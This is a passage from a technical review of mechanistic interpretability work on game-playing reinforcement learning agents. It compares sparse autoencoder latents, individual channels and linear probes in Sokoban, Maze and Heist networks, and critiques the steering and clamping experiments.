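The layer computes the gates $g$, $i$, $j$ and $o$ with 3 × 3 convolutions from the image, the layer below and its own previous $h$. The gate $g$ sets how much of the old cell state the layer keeps. Every value of $h$ lies between −1 and 1, and its sign can be meaningful.

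The autoencoder that Taufeeque and colleagues examined takes as input the 32 values of $h$ at one square of the last layer. The cell state is not part of its input, and it processes each moment separately.

Leaving out the cell state probably makes little difference. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a later study of the same network, replaced the previous cell state with its average at the start of every move, and the solve rate fell by 21%. Replacing $h$ in the same way left the agent unable to solve any level.

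Autoencoders also ignore change over time, which is a bigger loss. Six extra steps of computation before the first move raise the share of medium levels solved from 76.6% to 81.3%. Over those steps, a probe's predictions of where the boxes will go improve, although the screen stays the same. The agent sometimes gains this time by walking in a circle near the start of a level. When Taufeeque and colleagues made it stand still for the same number of steps instead, it then made the same moves for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. An autoencoder can represent how far the plan has got at a square, but not the process that extends the plan, because each input comes from a single moment.

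### Precision, recall and F1

The scoring starts with a label for every square at every time step, such as "this square is a target". The simulator supplies the labels for things on the board, and the agent's own later moves supply the labels for plans. For each latent, channel or probe, we then count the squares where it is active and the label is true ($TP$), where it is active and the label is false ($FP$), and where it is inactive and the label is true ($FN$):

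$$P = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad R = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision $P$ and recall $R$. Latent 244 in the Sokoban dictionary is active when the agent's next move is left. Its precision is 96.1% and its recall 63.2%, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 96.1 \times 63.2}{96.1 + 63.2} \approx 76.2 .$$

The matching channel has lower precision, 85.5%, but its recall is 84.6%, which gives an F1 of 85.1. The feature and the channel are 9 points apart on F1 but would be only about 5 apart on an ordinary average, because F1 is lower than the average when a unit is strong on one measure and weak on the other.

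Any positive value of a latent can count as active because latents are exactly zero most of the time, but channels almost never are, so they need a threshold. Some units respond one square away from the thing they track, probably because the encoder's 4 × 4 filters have no central square. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore also scored shifted versions of some features, since a target detector that was perfect except for this offset would otherwise get an F1 near zero.

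F1 also depends on how common the label is. Four squares in 100 are targets, so a unit that is always active gets 4% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of 7.7%. A next-move label applies to all 100 squares at once, so if the four moves are equally common, the same unit gets an F1 of 40%. F1 can therefore be used to rank units on the same concept, but not to compare scores across concepts.

### Seven latents and their channels

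Taufeeque and colleagues found seven latents they could interpret in a dictionary with $K = 8$. Three describe the board and four give the agent's next move. They noticed that individual channels carried the same information, and scored both the latents and the channels. They also trained linear probes on all the channels to predict the next moves. Each cell below gives F1, then precision and recall in brackets.

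| Concept | Channel | Latent | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target square | 97.8 (97.8, 97.7) | 98.0 (97.8, 98.1) | – |
| Unsolved box or target | 92.8 (94.9, 90.8) | 90.7 (95.3, 86.6) | – |
| Solved target | 93.0 (91.6, 94.6) | 91.6 (91.7, 91.5) | – |
| Next move up | 91.7 (95.7, 88.1) | 84.1 (93.9, 76.2) | 91.7 (97.5, 86.5) |
| Next move down | 88.8 (98.4, 80.8) | 87.6 (98.0, 79.1) | 91.9 (97.6, 86.9) |
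| Next move left | 85.1 (85.5, 84.6) | 76.2 (96.1, 63.2) | 85.0 (83.5, 86.6) |
| Next move right | 91.7 (97.0, 86.9) | 85.8 (94.6, 78.5) | 92.2 (97.6, 87.4) |

Only the target latent scores higher than its channel, by just 0.2. Channel 7 represents the unsolved and solved concepts with opposite signs. The dictionary splits them into separate latents, which both score slightly below the channel.

The next-move latents average 5.9 points below the channels. All of that gap comes from recall, which averages 74% for the latents and 85% for the channels. The latents' precision is slightly higher, at about 96% against 94%.

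The probes average only 0.9 points above the channels, mostly because of the "down" probe. This small gap is the strongest evidence in the table. A latent is active when a weighted sum of the channels is large enough, and a probe is trained with labels to find the best such sum. If the probe can't improve much on a single channel for these four concepts, no latent could have done so either.

The poor recall is unexplained. A next-move signal covers the whole board, so other latents may displace it from the eight active ones near boxes and targets. If so, the missed squares would cluster around objects. The dictionary may also have split "left" across several latents, since it has at least 512 of them for 32 channels. In that case, scoring those latents as a group, as *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* does, would recover the recall. Taufeeque and colleagues don't report either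 check.

It's also unclear how much the missing recall matters, because two different patterns would give the same square-by-square score. Latent 244 could be active on about 63 of the 100 squares every time the agent is about to move left, in which case averaging it over the board would catch every left move. Or it could be active on all 100 squares for 63% of the left moves and inactive for the rest.

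The dictionary did have one practical use. By looking at its latents, the team discovered that the last layer encodes signals for the next move, which the channels also carry. They then replaced the network's final layers with a seven-parameter rule that mostly averages each next-move signal over the board and picks the strongest. The rule matched 83% of the agent's moves on training levels. Unlike the original final layers, it works on boards of any size, and with it the agent solved 59 of 480 levels larger than 10 × 10 in both dimensions.

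### Path channels and plan-extension kernels

For *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and three co-authors went through all 96 channels of $h$ by hand. They assigned a meaning to 75 of them:

| Group | Channels |
|---|---|
| Future pushes of a box in one direction | 20 |
| Future moves of the agent in one direction | 10 |
| Plans that mix two or more directions | 29 |
| The agent's next move | 8 |
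| Targets, boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No clear meaning | 21 |

The first three groups, 59 channels in all, are the path channels. If a "box right" channel is strongly active on a square, the agent plans to push a box right from that square. Short-term path channels cover roughly the next 10 steps, and long-term ones cover steps 10 to 50. This lets the network store two plans for one square, such as a push right first and a push down later. Once the agent has made the first push, the second plan moves from the long-term channel to the short-term one.

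To test the grouping, the team erased the memory in selected channels before each move, so that the network had to recompute them from the current screen and the remaining channels. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, and erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't due only to the number of channels erased.

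They also edited channels to make the agent take a different move. The table gives the share of 10,000 transitions in which this worked and the results for probes on the same network.

| What the team edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next-move channels that cover the whole board | 99.7% ± 0.2 |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% ± 2.1 |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% ± 2.1 |
| Box-movement probe | 82.5% ± 2.5 |
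| Agent-movement probe | 20.7% ± 0.7 |

The team argues that probes do worse because they give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The evidence is weak for box movements, where the margins of error overlap, and much stronger for agent movements. Even for agent movements, the channels work only about half the time, because they affect the next move only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included steps when it was pushing one.

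Since the channels are readable, so are the weights between them. The network builds a plan as follows:

1. Filters on the image activate path channels on squares next to boxes, targets and the agent.
2. The 3 × 3 filters that connect a path channel to itself, which the team calls plan-extension kernels, copy the activation one square further along. One set extends paths forward from the box and another extends them backward from the target. Weaker filters between channels for different directions allow turns, so a path tends to go straight until something blocks it.
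3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which the same filters pass back along the path. This erases the path and lets an alternative grow.
4. Short-term channels for different directions inhibit each other on the same square, so the strongest plan wins.

The team tested the third step by forcing the negative values at obstacles to be positive. This stopped the neighbouring part of the plan from being erased in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and in 48.9% for short-term ones, where negative values also have other uses. The team also multiplied the recurrent filters by 1.2, reasoning that on large boards the plan fades before it reaches its end. The agent could then solve maze-like zigzag levels of up to 25 × 25 squares, while the original network failed above 15 × 15.

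A dictionary doesn't directly explain how one latent extends another, because the network's weights connect channels. Explaining this would require translating every filter through the decoder and encoder and accounting for the gates in between. When the channels are already interpretable, working with them is simpler.

The channel account also has gaps. The team fitted each channel's activations with 17 simple features, five for what is on the board and 12 for future moves. The average correlation was 66% for box channels, 51% for agent channels and 48% for channels that mix directions. Even for box channels, this leaves more than half the variance unexplained. Some of that variance probably doesn't count against the account, since the features are only on or off while the activations are graded, and the network also represents plans that it later rejects. The account also doesn't explain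 how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another.

Automatic labelling found similar groups of channels in four more networks trained from different random starts, with 28 to 36 plan-related channels in each. The automatic labels match the hand-made box and agent labels with an F1 of only 73.7%, so the counts are approximate.

### What seven scores leave out

Taufeeque and colleagues concluded that every interpretable feature in the dictionary was already present in a single channel, and that the autoencoder made interpretability worse for the next-move features. Their scores support this for the seven concepts they tested, but provide much less evidence about the rest of the dictionary.

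Seven latents are at most 1.4% of a dictionary with 512 or more. The team scored only the concepts they had recognised, so a latent for anything else had no label to match. Selecting autoencoders by visual inspection may also have favoured this result, because a dictionary that recombined the channels into unfamiliar features was more likely to fail the inspection than one that copied readable channels.

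The channels also have their biggest advantage in the last layer, where each next move has its own channel. The later labels show where a dictionary could improve on the channels. Of the 32 channels in that layer, 13 mix plans for several directions or mix plans with something else, and two have no label. For example, no channel is just for pushing boxes down. Channel 18 carries noisy signals for both down and left, and channel 22 carries right and, more weakly, down. A latent that isolated "box down" would be a clear improvement. The test would be easy to run because the network and code are public and the future pushes are known from recorded games.

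Even the target channel, with its F1 of 97.8, doesn't represent only targets. The later study describes it as positive on targets and negative on squares that a box will cross, and a threshold on positive values misses the negative ones. Setting the channel to zero to hide the targets would also remove part of the plan. A separate latent for each sign might avoid this, but the team didn't report whether the dictionary had one for the negative values.

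Finally, they didn't intervene on any latent, and their own probes show why this matters. To edit the activations $\mathbf{h}$ along a probe's direction $\mathbf{p}$, they used

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \frac{\mathbf{p}}{\lVert \mathbf{p} \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - \mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{p}),$$

the smallest change that raises the probe's score to $\alpha$. (Adding a fixed multiple of $\mathbf{p}$ made the agent move at random.) The probe for the directions in which boxes will move had an F1 of 86.4, and edits along it changed behaviour as intended 43.7% of the time. The probe for which box the agent will move next had an F1 of 74.2, but its edits worked only 5.5% of the time. A unit can therefore predict the agent's plan well and have almost no influence on it. The next-move latents probably do have influence, since they resemble channels that control the move almost perfectly, but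 the other latents could go either way.

### Dictionaries for other recurrent agents and world models

The Sokoban dictionary appears to be the only published one for a recurrent game-playing agent. The closest work uses a different kind of network or a different method.

*WriteSAE* (2026) develops autoencoders for recurrent state, but it builds on work on recurrent language models such as Mamba and RWKV. Learned world models, which predict how a game responds to the player's actions, are another natural candidate. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) studied two of them on the Atari games Breakout and Pong, using probes instead of a dictionary. Linear probes could read object positions and scores from both models, and nonlinear probes were only marginally better. Shifting the hidden states along the probes' directions changed the models' predictions in a related way. These games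 would suit a matching test because the probes found the labelled features in both models.

*Beyond Task Success* trains TopK autoencoders on robot-control models that imagine future states. Its preprocessing would be a poor choice for Sokoban. It subtracts each activation vector's own mean and scales the result to length 1, which removes the activation's overall strength. The Sokoban network depends on that strength, because the more active of two competing plans suppresses the other.

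The best case for dictionaries comes from transformers that solve mazes. An earlier project had used linear probes to find the maze's connections in such models, but struggled to change the models' behaviour by editing along the probes' directions. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) therefore used sparse autoencoders. One model appeared to represent a connection as a combination of features, including one tied to the semicolon in the maze's text description, rather than as a single direction. Editing along a probe's direction also changes the semicolon feature, which may be why the earlier edits failed.

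This is the reverse of the Sokoban result, and the architecture may explain the difference. The activations here are from the transformer's residual stream, a running total that every layer adds to, and its design doesn't favour individual units over other directions. The dictionary had no readable channel to compete with. In DRC(3,3), the gates and the tanh act on each channel separately, which makes the channels a privileged basis.

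*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) avoids choosing labels to fit the autoencoder by defining behavioural events without it. The paper then scores a robot policy's latents against those events and edits latents while the robot acts. The edits keep the autoencoder's reconstruction error, so that the change comes from the chosen latent and not from what the autoencoder failed to reproduce.

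### A matching test for the maze agent

The same scoring would work for the maze agent, because the dictionary's features could be compared with its eleven known cheese-tracking channels. The autoencoder would train on activations from the 128-channel layer, with one vector per square.

The labels need more care than in Sokoban because the maze's squares don't line up with the layer's 16 × 16 positions, so the cheese can overlap two or more of them. Every position that overlaps the cheese should count as positive, and scoring should ignore the ring of positions around it, since convolutions blur an object into its surroundings. The concept is also very rare. A unit that is active at the cheese and on 1% of the other 255 positions has about 2.5 false positives per maze, which gives it a precision of 28% and an F1 of about 44, even though it never misses the cheese.

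Some mazes should have the cheese in the top-right 5 × 5 squares, as in training, some should have it elsewhere, and some should have no cheese. Without the last two kinds, a latent that responds to the corner would be mistaken for a cheese latent. One set of mazes would be used to choose the thresholds, shifts and candidate latents, and a fresh set would be used to compute the scores. Otherwise, the best of several hundred latents would score well partly by luck. Margins of error should come from resampling whole mazes, because positions within a maze aren't independent.

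We would use the fresh mazes to score the candidate latents, each of the eleven channels, the sum of those eleven channels, and a linear probe on all 128 channels. The result could be a match, a split or a miss.

A **match** means that one latent scores as well as the best of the eleven channels, within the margin of error, wherever the cheese is. The latent's decoder column then shows whether the dictionary added anything. If almost all its weight is on channel 55, the latent is a copy of that channel. If the weight is spread over several cheese channels and the latent scores above each of them and close to the probe, it has usefully combined them. The Sokoban target latent would count as a match, with an F1 of 98.0 against 97.8.

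In a **split**, no single latent reaches the channels' score, but a few latents, chosen on the first set of mazes, reach it together. Suppose three latents each have 95% precision and detect a different third of the cheese. Each has an F1 of about 49, but together they reach 97. A split could reflect a real difference in the network, for example if one latent is active only in the parts of the maze where channel 42 affects behaviour. If the pieces don't correspond to anything that changes the mouse's behaviour, the split is just a by-product of a wide dictionary.

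The result is a miss if neither one latent nor a small group reaches the channels' score. To find out why, we could run the linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations. If the probe can still locate the cheese, the autoencoder has kept the information but spread it over many latents; otherwise, it has lost the information. A latent that is active on the top-right corner with or without cheese would also be a miss, however well it scored on mazes like those in training.

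Such a match would show only that the dictionary can recover what people found by eye. The network may also track the cheese outside the eleven channels. Training a second autoencoder on the other 117 could reveal such features, and a probe on those channels would show how much information about the cheese they contain.

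## Testing features by intervention in the Procgen Heist agent

Taufeeque and colleagues scored their latents but never clamped one to see whether the agent's behaviour changed. A master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, supervised by Jonathan Shock, ran that test on an agent that plays Heist. Its summary, *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, describes clamping single channels and the latents of a dictionary. The researchers conclude that both the network and the dictionary use the same channels for every target.

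### An agent that takes the blue key first

A Heist level has up to four targets: three keys and a gem. The thesis uses the small network from *Understanding RL Vision*, which has five convolutional layers instead of IMPALA's 15, because a smaller network leaves less to analyse. The researchers trained it with PPO, a standard algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. Training took about 800 million steps on an unlimited supply of new levels. Most of the results come from one of the 60 saved checkpoints.

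The researchers first tested how the agent chooses between targets, expecting it to take the most efficient one. They built a cross-shaped maze with no locks and a different target in each of the four arms. The agent could walk straight to the gem, the only target that ends the level, but it took the blue key first in 93% of trials.

In training levels with all three keys, the locks force the order blue, green, red, gem, so "take the keys in order" and "get to the gem" earned the same reward. The agent learned the order and still followed it when the locks were removed. Langosco and colleagues saw similar behavior in their keys-and-chests game, where the agent collected keys it didn't need, which they point out would lower its time-discounted return. The loss is small, which may be why the behavior persists. At a discount factor of 0.999, a 30-step detour reduces the discounted reward by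 about 3%.

### The same channels at different strengths

To see how the network represents its current target, the researchers built a T-shaped maze with the agent at the base. They ran the agent through it once and recorded each step four times, with the blue key, the green key, the red key or the gem at the target position. The route was identical in all four recordings, so any difference came from the target. For each channel they computed the mean activation over the grid,

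$$m_c^{(e)}(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j} h^{(e)}_{c,i,j}(t),$$

where $e$ is the target, $t$ is the step and $N$ is the number of grid positions.

In the channels that differed most between targets, the four curves rose and fell together at different heights. The correlation between curves for different targets averaged 0.956 in conv3a and 0.931 in conv4a, the last convolutional layer analysed in the thesis. The researchers found no channel in these layers that was active for one target and quiet for the others. They conclude that how strongly a shared channel activates encodes the target.

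The high correlations are weaker evidence for this than they look. Constant differences in height do not affect correlation, and the walls and the moving agent are the same in all four recordings, so even a channel that does not respond to the target would produce curves with a correlation of 1. An ordinary key detector could also produce parallel curves, because on an 8 × 8 grid a response of 6.4 at the key's position raises the mean by 0.1 for as long as the key is there. The four separate heights in one channel are better evidence, because a detector for a single target would not produce them.

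There is also more than one way to share channels. Suppose two channels have these mean strengths for three of the targets:

| Target | Both channels rise together | Channels rank the targets differently |
|---|---|---|
| Blue key | (1, 1) | (1, 3) |
| Red key | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Green key | (3, 3) | (3, 1) |

No channel specialises in either case. In the middle column, all three targets lie along one direction, so a dictionary cannot usefully separate them. In the right-hand column, each target has its own direction, at least 26 degrees from the others. A sparse autoencoder should be able to separate these, because representing the red key with its own latent gives an L1 penalty of 2.83, compared with 3.16 for a mixture of the blue and green latents.

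The researchers could tell these cases apart with data they already have. They could compute each channel's mean activation for each of the four targets, which gives four points in 32 dimensions, one per channel, and check whether the points lie close to a line. If they do, the network uses one graded signal. Four points can span at most three dimensions, and the more they span, the more a dictionary should be able to find.

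A graded signal could encode how much of the level remains rather than the target itself. The agent normally sees a blue key at the start of an episode and only a gem at the end. In every level with three keys, the agent collects them in a fixed order, so the target is the red key exactly when two keys are gone.

### One offset for a whole layer

If strength determines the target, changing the strength everywhere should change the target. The researchers added a single number $\delta$ to every activation in a layer and ran the agent in the cross maze. They tried a range of values of $\delta$ for each layer and recorded which target the agent collected.

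| Layer | Offset | Target | How often the agent collected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv4a | 0 | Blue key | 93% |
| conv4a | +4.8 | Green key | 94% |
| conv4a | −5.8 | Red key | 52% |
| conv2a | +0.30 | Red key | 75% |
| conv2a | +0.40 | Gem | 12.2% |
| conv1a | Best value | Gem | 50% |

The agent mostly kept its ability to navigate, although it more often collected nothing at the extreme offsets. The researchers had also tried other steering methods, including adding or subtracting a vector for one object, as Mini and colleagues did with the mouse, and found them far less precise.

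They explain the green result by how activations change over an episode. Activations in conv4a start strongly negative and rise as the agent collects things, so a positive offset makes an early state resemble a later one, in which the agent should go for the green key. By the same reasoning, a larger positive offset should lead to the red key, and a still larger one to the gem. The offsets for the red key and the gem follow that order in conv2a. In conv4a, however, the red key needs a negative offset. The researchers are unsure why, but suggest that the signal might wrap around.

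The arithmetic of a convolution suggests a simpler reason for the unpredictability. If the shifted activations go straight into the next layer, then away from the edges of the grid the offset has the same effect as changing that layer's biases:

$$b'_k = b_k + \delta \sum_{c,u,v} W_{k,c,u,v}.$$

A uniform positive offset moves channel $k$ of the next layer up if the channel's weights have a positive sum and down if they have a negative sum. The offset therefore pushes each channel differently, and the pushes reflect the accidental sums of the weights as much as anything the network uses to choose a target. The researchers accept that the offsets may steer the agent through a different mechanism from the one it normally uses.

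The percentages are also the best values from each sweep, so they are somewhat too high because the measurements are noisy. Noise could hardly explain the green key's rise from a few percent to 94%, though. Testing the chosen offset on new mazes would give an unbiased figure.

### Negative regions and the clamping test

The researchers next found that, in channel 18 of conv4a, strongly negative activations cover parts of the maze the agent hasn't yet visited. When the agent collects a key, activations in the region around it jump to nearly zero. The channel's mean activation rises from −12.6 to −0.8 over one episode. The researchers call this *spatial gating*.

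The test was to set the activations to zero in three regions of the cross maze and leave one arm untouched. The maze did not change, and the agent could still walk anywhere. It went to the untouched arm in 100% of trials. When the targets were shuffled between the arms, the agent still avoided the zeroed regions. The effect therefore depends on location, not on a particular key.

The researchers found that 13 of the 32 channels were enough to keep the success rate at 100%. They used backward elimination, which removes channels one at a time and keeps only those whose removal hurts performance. Removing one more channel lowered the success rate by up to 25%. These 13 may not be the only such set, because the order of removal can determine which of two redundant channels is kept. The summary also omits the number of trials, without which the 100% rate means little. With no failures in 100 trials,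 for example, the true failure rate could still be about 3%.

This is the best causal evidence in the thesis, and it supports only part of the researchers' explanation. They say the negative values mark places worth visiting and also suppress future objectives until it is time to pursue them. If the negative values suppressed an objective, setting them to zero should have attracted the agent to it. The agent stayed away instead, which fits marking but contradicts suppression.

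The clamp sets every activation in the region to zero, including the positive ones, which may represent corridors, walls and keys. If the agent cannot detect a path or a key in three arms, it could choose the fourth for that reason alone. The result may therefore come from blinding the agent to those arms, as the CoinRun researchers blinded theirs to buzzsaws. A fairer test would replace the activations with those of an empty corridor, which would remove the target and leave the path visible.

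### What a negative value can do

Whether the negative values matter depends on the network's next operation. A ReLU never outputs a negative number, so a channel with a mean of −12.6 must hold pre-ReLU activations. If the next operation is a ReLU, it turns both −12.6 and −0.8 into zero. The table shows how several possible next operations would transform a small block of positions, all at −12, before and after clamping the block to zero.

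| Next step | Output from −12 | Output from 0 | Does clamping change anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0 | No |
| Average or max pooling, then ReLU | 0 | 0 | No |
| Root-mean-square pooling | 12 | 0 | Yes, it removes a strong signal |
| A filter with weight −0.5, with no ReLU in between | 6 | 0 | Yes |

Under either of the top two rows, spatial gating through negative values could not work as described. Clamping would affect the agent only by also erasing positive activations, or at the edges of a region, where average pooling mixes negative values with positive ones. Root-mean-square pooling squares each value before averaging, so a large negative number is as strong a signal as a large positive one. Clamping it to zero would remove a marker, as the researchers propose.

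The network's code would show which row applies. An experiment could also settle it by zeroing only the negative values in a region. If the agent still avoided the region, the effect would come from the negative values.

An autoencoder trained on signed activations gets much of its explained variance from reproducing the difference between −12.6 and −0.8. If a ReLU removes that difference in the next step, some of the dictionary's latents represent something that never affects the agent, and a dictionary trained on the values after the ReLU would describe the agent better.

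### Probes from layer to layer

The researchers trained linear probes on each layer to predict the current target and the direction the agent should move. The table covers four of the five convolutional layers and the three fully connected layers.

| Probe accuracy | conv1a | conv2a | conv3a | conv4a | fc1 | fc2 | fc3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 20.0% | 96.6% | 99.3% | 97.6% | 87.5% | 76.8% | 20.4% |
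| Direction | 25.1% | 42.7% | 63.6% | 51.7% | 62.9% | 67.3% | 21.1% |

They interpret this as two stages, in which the convolutional layers identify the target and the fully connected layers turn it into a direction. The target row fits that account well, but the direction row fits it less well because accuracy is already 63.6% at conv3a, falls at conv4a and ends only 3.7 points higher at fc2.

The target probe's task is also easy, because in ordinary play the keys still on the screen determine the next target. A probe can therefore reach 99.3% by detecting whether a blue key is present. Testing the probe in the unlocked cross maze, on the 7% of trials in which the agent does not take the blue key first, would show whether the layer represents the agent's choice or only the objects in view.

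The probe's accuracy is lowest at conv1a, where it does no better than guessing, yet the researchers found individual channels in that layer that identify particular objects with more than 90% accuracy: five for blue keys, five for red keys and three for the gem. They suggest that the layer holds these signals in separate channels and that later layers combine them into something a linear probe can use. But a linear probe reads all the channels at once and could use the accurate ones. The gap probably comes from a difference in how the two accuracies were measured. If the four targets are equally common, a channel that never detects anything would still score 75% on "blue or not blue". A channel's score may also come from its largest value anywhere on the grid, which a linear probe cannot compute.

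The drop at fc3 has a similar problem. If that layer produces the action probabilities, the agent's next move must be readable from it, and a direction accuracy of 21.1% would point to a fault in the probe. If the layer outputs only the critic's value estimate, a single number, we would expect chance accuracy.

The specialised channels in conv1a, the network's first layer, limit the thesis's main claim. Each detects a single object, so shared channels appear only in the later layers, where the agent's progress through the level starts to matter.

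### Clamping latents in conv3a and conv4a

Superposition would produce a channel that responds to four targets, and sparse autoencoders are designed to undo superposition. The researchers therefore trained five autoencoders on each of conv3a and conv4a, with 128 latents for 32 channels. They expected the autoencoders to find a separate latent for each target if the network stored each one in its own direction.

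Their training loss weights each latent by the length of its decoder column,

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\, \lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert ,$$

which removes the need to fix the columns at length 1. Since the columns can differ in length, the size of a latent alone doesn't show how strongly it affects the reconstruction, and a clamp at 10 can be large for one latent and negligible for another.

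The reconstructions preserved almost all of the agent's reward at both layers. The researchers then ran the same test on channels and latents. They placed the four targets at the ends of a forked maze, clamped one channel or latent at one grid position to a chosen value, and recorded which target the agent went for. Clamping latent $i$ at a position to the value $a$ changes the reconstruction there by

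$$\Delta \hat{\mathbf{x}} = (a - f_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i .$$

In the original conv4a, individual channels redirected the agent to several targets, and different ranges of values tended to work for different targets. Each of the 37 most successful latents also worked for more than one target, and a single latent could redirect the agent to different targets at different strengths. The researchers conclude that the shared channels are a real property of the network and not a sign of polysemanticity, in which one unit carries several unrelated features.

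### Does the result rule out polysemanticity?

The conclusion is justified only if the autoencoder could have found separate targets, and no reported result shows that it could. The thesis summary gives no L0, so these dictionaries may have copied the channels. If latent $i$ is a copy of channel $c$, its decoder column has one nonzero entry, so $\Delta\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ changes only that channel. Clamping the latent is then the same experiment as clamping the channel, and the results must agree. All five autoencoders in a layer could agree for the same reason.

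A second weakness of the clamps, which the researchers acknowledge, is that most of the successful ones lie well beyond the 99.9th percentile of the unit's normal values. On an 8 × 8 grid, a latent takes 12,800 values in a 200-step episode, and about 13 of them exceed that percentile. The threshold is therefore not extreme by itself, particularly for a latent that responds to a single key, but the later layers have had no training on values well beyond it. If a latent never exceeds 3 in ordinary play and the agent changes course only at 10, the experiment shows that the later layers have some weight on that latent's direction, but not that the latent ever determines the agent's target.

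Several units may act together, each at a normal strength. In the mouse agent, setting eleven cheese channels to +1.0 worked slightly better than setting one of them to +5.5. A similar test on the Heist agent would clamp a group of latents, each to its usual value when a green key is present.

The clamp's location also complicates the test. Each clamp acts at one grid position, in or near one of the arms. A latent that represented only "there is something worth reaching here" would draw the agent into whichever arm contained the clamp, and the test would count this as redirection to that arm's target. Moving the clamp to the other arms would then make the latent appear to represent all four targets. The fully connected layers have separate weights for each position, so the clamp value needed could also differ between arms, and each target would appear to have its own range of values. The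 researchers shuffled the targets between arms when they clamped whole regions, but they describe no such shuffle for single-position clamps.

Three explanations would therefore produce the published pattern for latents, though they make different predictions about experiments that are easy to run.

| Explanation | Mean activations for the four targets | Targets swap arms, clamp stays in place |
|---|---|---|
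| Each channel carries one graded signal | Lie close to a line | Agent follows the target that matches the clamped strength |
| Targets have separate directions, and the autoencoder copied the channels | Spread over two or three dimensions | Varies from channel to channel |
| The latent marks a place worth visiting | Either | Agent keeps going to the clamped arm |

The target probe's 99.3% accuracy does not favour any of the three, because a linear probe can tell the targets apart even if they do not have separate directions. Suppose a single graded signal $s$ is 1 for blue, 2 for green, 3 for red and 4 for the gem. A linear probe that gives target $k$ the score $ks - k^2/2$ always picks the right one. At $s = 2$, the four scores are 1.5, 2, 1.5 and 0, so the probe picks green. A probe trained only to separate green from everything else would be more informative. It would succeed if green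 had its own direction but fail if the targets lay along one line, because one threshold on $s$ cannot separate 2 from both 1 and 3.

Some successes can also occur by chance. If the agent takes the blue key first 93% of the time in the forked maze, as it does in the cross maze, about 7 of every 100 clamps with no effect would still end at another target. Choosing the 37 most successful latents reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Clamping along random directions of the same length would give a baseline. If these redirected the agent as often as the latents did, the test would reflect how sensitive the later layers are to any large disturbance.

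Even if the graded-signal explanation is right, a channel with four activation levels for four targets carries more than one thing in the ordinary sense. It isn't polysemantic in the sense of carrying *unrelated* features, because the activation levels are all values of one variable, the agent's progress through the game level. This seems the most natural reading of the channel results, but the dictionary adds little support for it, because a dictionary that copied its input would give the same result whether or not the channels were polysemantic.

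### Why the mouse had dedicated goal channels

The Maze agent's network had channels that tracked the cheese, while the Heist agent's later layers seem to have no channels for a particular target. The researchers attribute the difference to the number of goals, because a network can dedicate channels to a single goal but may reuse a common set for several. The two agents also differ in other ways.

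| | Maze agent | Heist agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Cheese | Up to three keys, then a gem |
| Convolutional layers | 15 | 5 |
| Channels in the main layer studied | 128 | 32 |
| Regularity in the training levels | Cheese always in the top-right 5 × 5 squares | Keys always in the same order |
| How researchers looked for goal channels | Maps of single channels as the cheese moved | Mean activation over the grid, then clamping |

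The CoinRun agent in *Understanding RL Vision* is evidence against network size as the explanation, even though a layer with 32 channels has less room for specialized channels than one with 128. That agent used the same small design, and its directions for buzzsaws, coins and enemies were each close to a single channel. A small network can therefore dedicate channels to objects when it has to track several at once. In Heist, only one target matters at a time and the order never changes, so a single signal for progress is enough.

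This suggests that the fixed order may matter more than the number of goals. The researchers could test this by training the same five-layer network on a version of Heist where the order of the locks varies randomly between levels. Progress would then no longer identify the next target, so the network would need another way to represent it. Training the same network on levels with only a gem would separately test the effect of having one goal. Each experiment would change only one row of the table, whereas the two existing agents differ in more than one.

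The search method may also explain part of the difference. Averaging over the grid hides a channel that is positive at one object and negative elsewhere, as channel 55 was for the mouse. The clamping tests should have caught a strong channel of this kind, but only if the clamped values were within the range where it normally works.

### Other dictionaries for game policies

The Heist and Sokoban dictionaries appear to be the only published ones trained on the convolutional activations of a game-playing policy. No one seems to have published one for the mouse network, although its channels are the best understood of any of these agents. Trim and Grayston applied clustering to that network, and most other follow-ups used probes or direct edits. DuPlessie trained autoencoders only on a fully connected layer, and the agent in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* is a transformer.

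*Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares five agents trained with different exploration and learning methods on CoinRun, another Procgen game. It uses reconstructions from a variational autoencoder, which compresses its input into a smooth code instead of a sparse one, to judge how much detail each agent's internal representation keeps. It also uses heat maps to show which parts of the screen influence the agent, but neither method yields a list of units to clamp.

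For MiniGrid, a set of simple gridworld tasks, *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) makes the policy sparse during training by penalising connections and pruning the network, so that it separates into modules. On Pong, the method produced a policy with 37 parameters that reached an average score of 21, the maximum. Inspecting it exposed a flaw in Pong policies that other researchers had found earlier. That agent received six numbers (the positions of the paddles and the ball, and the ball's velocity) instead of an image, so a convolutional policy would be much harder to shrink. The method also explains a new network built to be readable, not an existing one as a dictionary does.

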